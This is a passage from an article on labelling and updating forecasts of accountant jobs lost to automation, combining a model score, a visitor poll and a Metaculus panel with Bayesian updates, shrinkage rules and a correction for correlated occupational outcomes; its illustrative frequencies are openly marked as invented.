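| Sources | Model 17%, visitors 20%, forecasting panel 34% |
| Plausible number of jobs | 1.24 to 1.51 million in 2030, compared with 1.45 million in 2025 |
| Official projection | 5% growth between 2024 and 2034 |
| Last updated | 5 December 2026 |

The range of jobs comes from applying the middle half of the panel's forecast for financial specialists to the number of accountants. It helps readers who find probabilities hard to picture, and shows that employment could also grow. The label should include a note that the outcome has about an even chance of falling outside this range. It should also make clear that the gap from 17% to 34% is disagreement between sources, not a margin of error, because all three figures could be too low.

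A more detailed page should show how much the panel's forecasters disagree. The front page of Metaculus' employment forecasts shows only medians, which Metaculus admits can mask disagreement, but its dashboard reports both the width of the combined forecast and the average distance between an individual's forecast and the combined one. Both are large when confident forecasters contradict one another, but only the width is large when everyone is equally unsure. For financial specialists, the middle half of the combined forecast widens from 18 points in 2030 to 30 in 2035, and the average distance rises from 5.8% to 10.2% of the question's range.

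Pay might matter as much as job numbers to someone choosing a career. The same dashboard shows a median forecast of 4.4% growth in financial specialists' median hourly wage between 2025 and 2030, although it also shows a forecast decline in their number.

### When the next job count arrives

BLS should publish the May 2026 estimate in spring 2027. Suppose it shows 1,420,500 accountants, a fall of 2%. Because each estimate averages six survey rounds and only two are new, the two new rounds could average about 6% below the two they replaced.

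The site can use past data to decide how much to react to an early fall. Suppose that 60% of the occupations that went on to shrink by a tenth in five years had fallen by at least 2% in their first year, compared with 20% of the others. These figures are invented, but anyone with the OEWS files could calculate real ones. An early fall is then three times as likely in an occupation that will shrink by a tenth, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that outcome by 3.

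That factor would come from only about five separate five-year periods, so the site should shrink it. One simple rule is to raise it to the power *n*/(*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of periods. With five periods the power is a half, and the factor falls from 3 to 1.73.

The site applies this factor only to the score's 17%, which rises to 26%. The panel's members will have seen the new count and can revise their forecasts, so applying the factor to those forecasts would count the same information twice. If the panel's forecast rises from 34% to 40% and the poll stays at 20%, the pool rises from 27% to 33%. Without shrinkage it would rise to 37%.

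If the count had stayed level, the same invented frequencies would give a factor of 0.5, or 0.71 after shrinkage, and the score's forecast would fall to 13%. If a site updates only after the count falls, its forecasts will therefore drift upwards.

### Why 800 occupations are not 800 tests

The yearly count can also improve the weights if the site asks one-year questions about every occupation and scores the answers. One year of answers on about 800 occupations provides less evidence than that number suggests, because their outcomes are not independent when they share a shock such as a recession.

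The BLS review's record of projections shows that total US employment grew 3.5 percentage points less than projected by 2018, a shortfall of 5.2 million jobs, and that 18 of the 26 supposedly threatened occupations grew less than projected. If misses were independent and equally likely in either direction, 18 or more of the 26 would fall short about 4% of the time. So many may have fallen short partly because writers chose occupations they expected to struggle.

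The formula used earlier for forecasters with overlapping information also gives the effective number of independent tests. If the errors for any two occupations have a correlation of *r*, then *N* occupations are equivalent to *n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent tests, and *n* is never more than 1/*r*.

The projection record gives a rough estimate of the correlation *r*. The typical miss was about 20 points for the 26 occupations and 3.5 for the whole economy, and dividing the square of the second by the square of the first gives about 0.03. The correlation is probably higher among occupations that share a technology, so the table assumes 0.05. The last column uses the shrinkage rule *n*/(*n* + 50), from the work on mixing human and model forecasts, to calculate how far the weights should move from their starting values towards those the new data favour.

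| Occupations scored in one year | Independent tests | How far the weights move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 8% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 15% |
| 800 | 19.5 | 28% |
| 800, wrongly treated as independent | 800 | 94% |

Suppose the score has 75% of the combined weight and the poll has 25%, and one year's results suggest a split of 100 to 0. The new split should be 82 to 18. Treating every occupation as independent would make it almost 99 to 1, so a single unusual year could leave the visitors' poll with almost no weight.

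The panel's weight will take longer to settle. Metaculus has questions for 2027 on only five of its 15 occupational groups, and their results will not be known until 2028. If the two years did not share the same shock, a second year of data on 800 occupations would add about another 20 independent tests, so extra years would help much more than extra occupations.

### What a site with no budget could do

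The full procedure needs someone to fit the formula, run the new poll and update the forecast every spring. A site run by one person could skip the pooled number and show the score and the poll separately, as the accountant page did in June 2026, but the site would still have to correct the labels.

The score could appear as "39 out of 100 for resemblance to jobs we consider replaceable", with the date of the model version and the previous score of 69. The poll could appear as "7,029 votes since 2019", with the number of people who chose each of the five answers instead of a converted percentage. Neither label should include the word "chance".

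The site could put links beside them to the official projection for accountants and Metaculus's forecast for financial specialists, both free to read, with the date of each. Asking the question from step 4 would take only a small change to the page. The site could leave the answers unpooled until 2031, when they can be checked against the official count.
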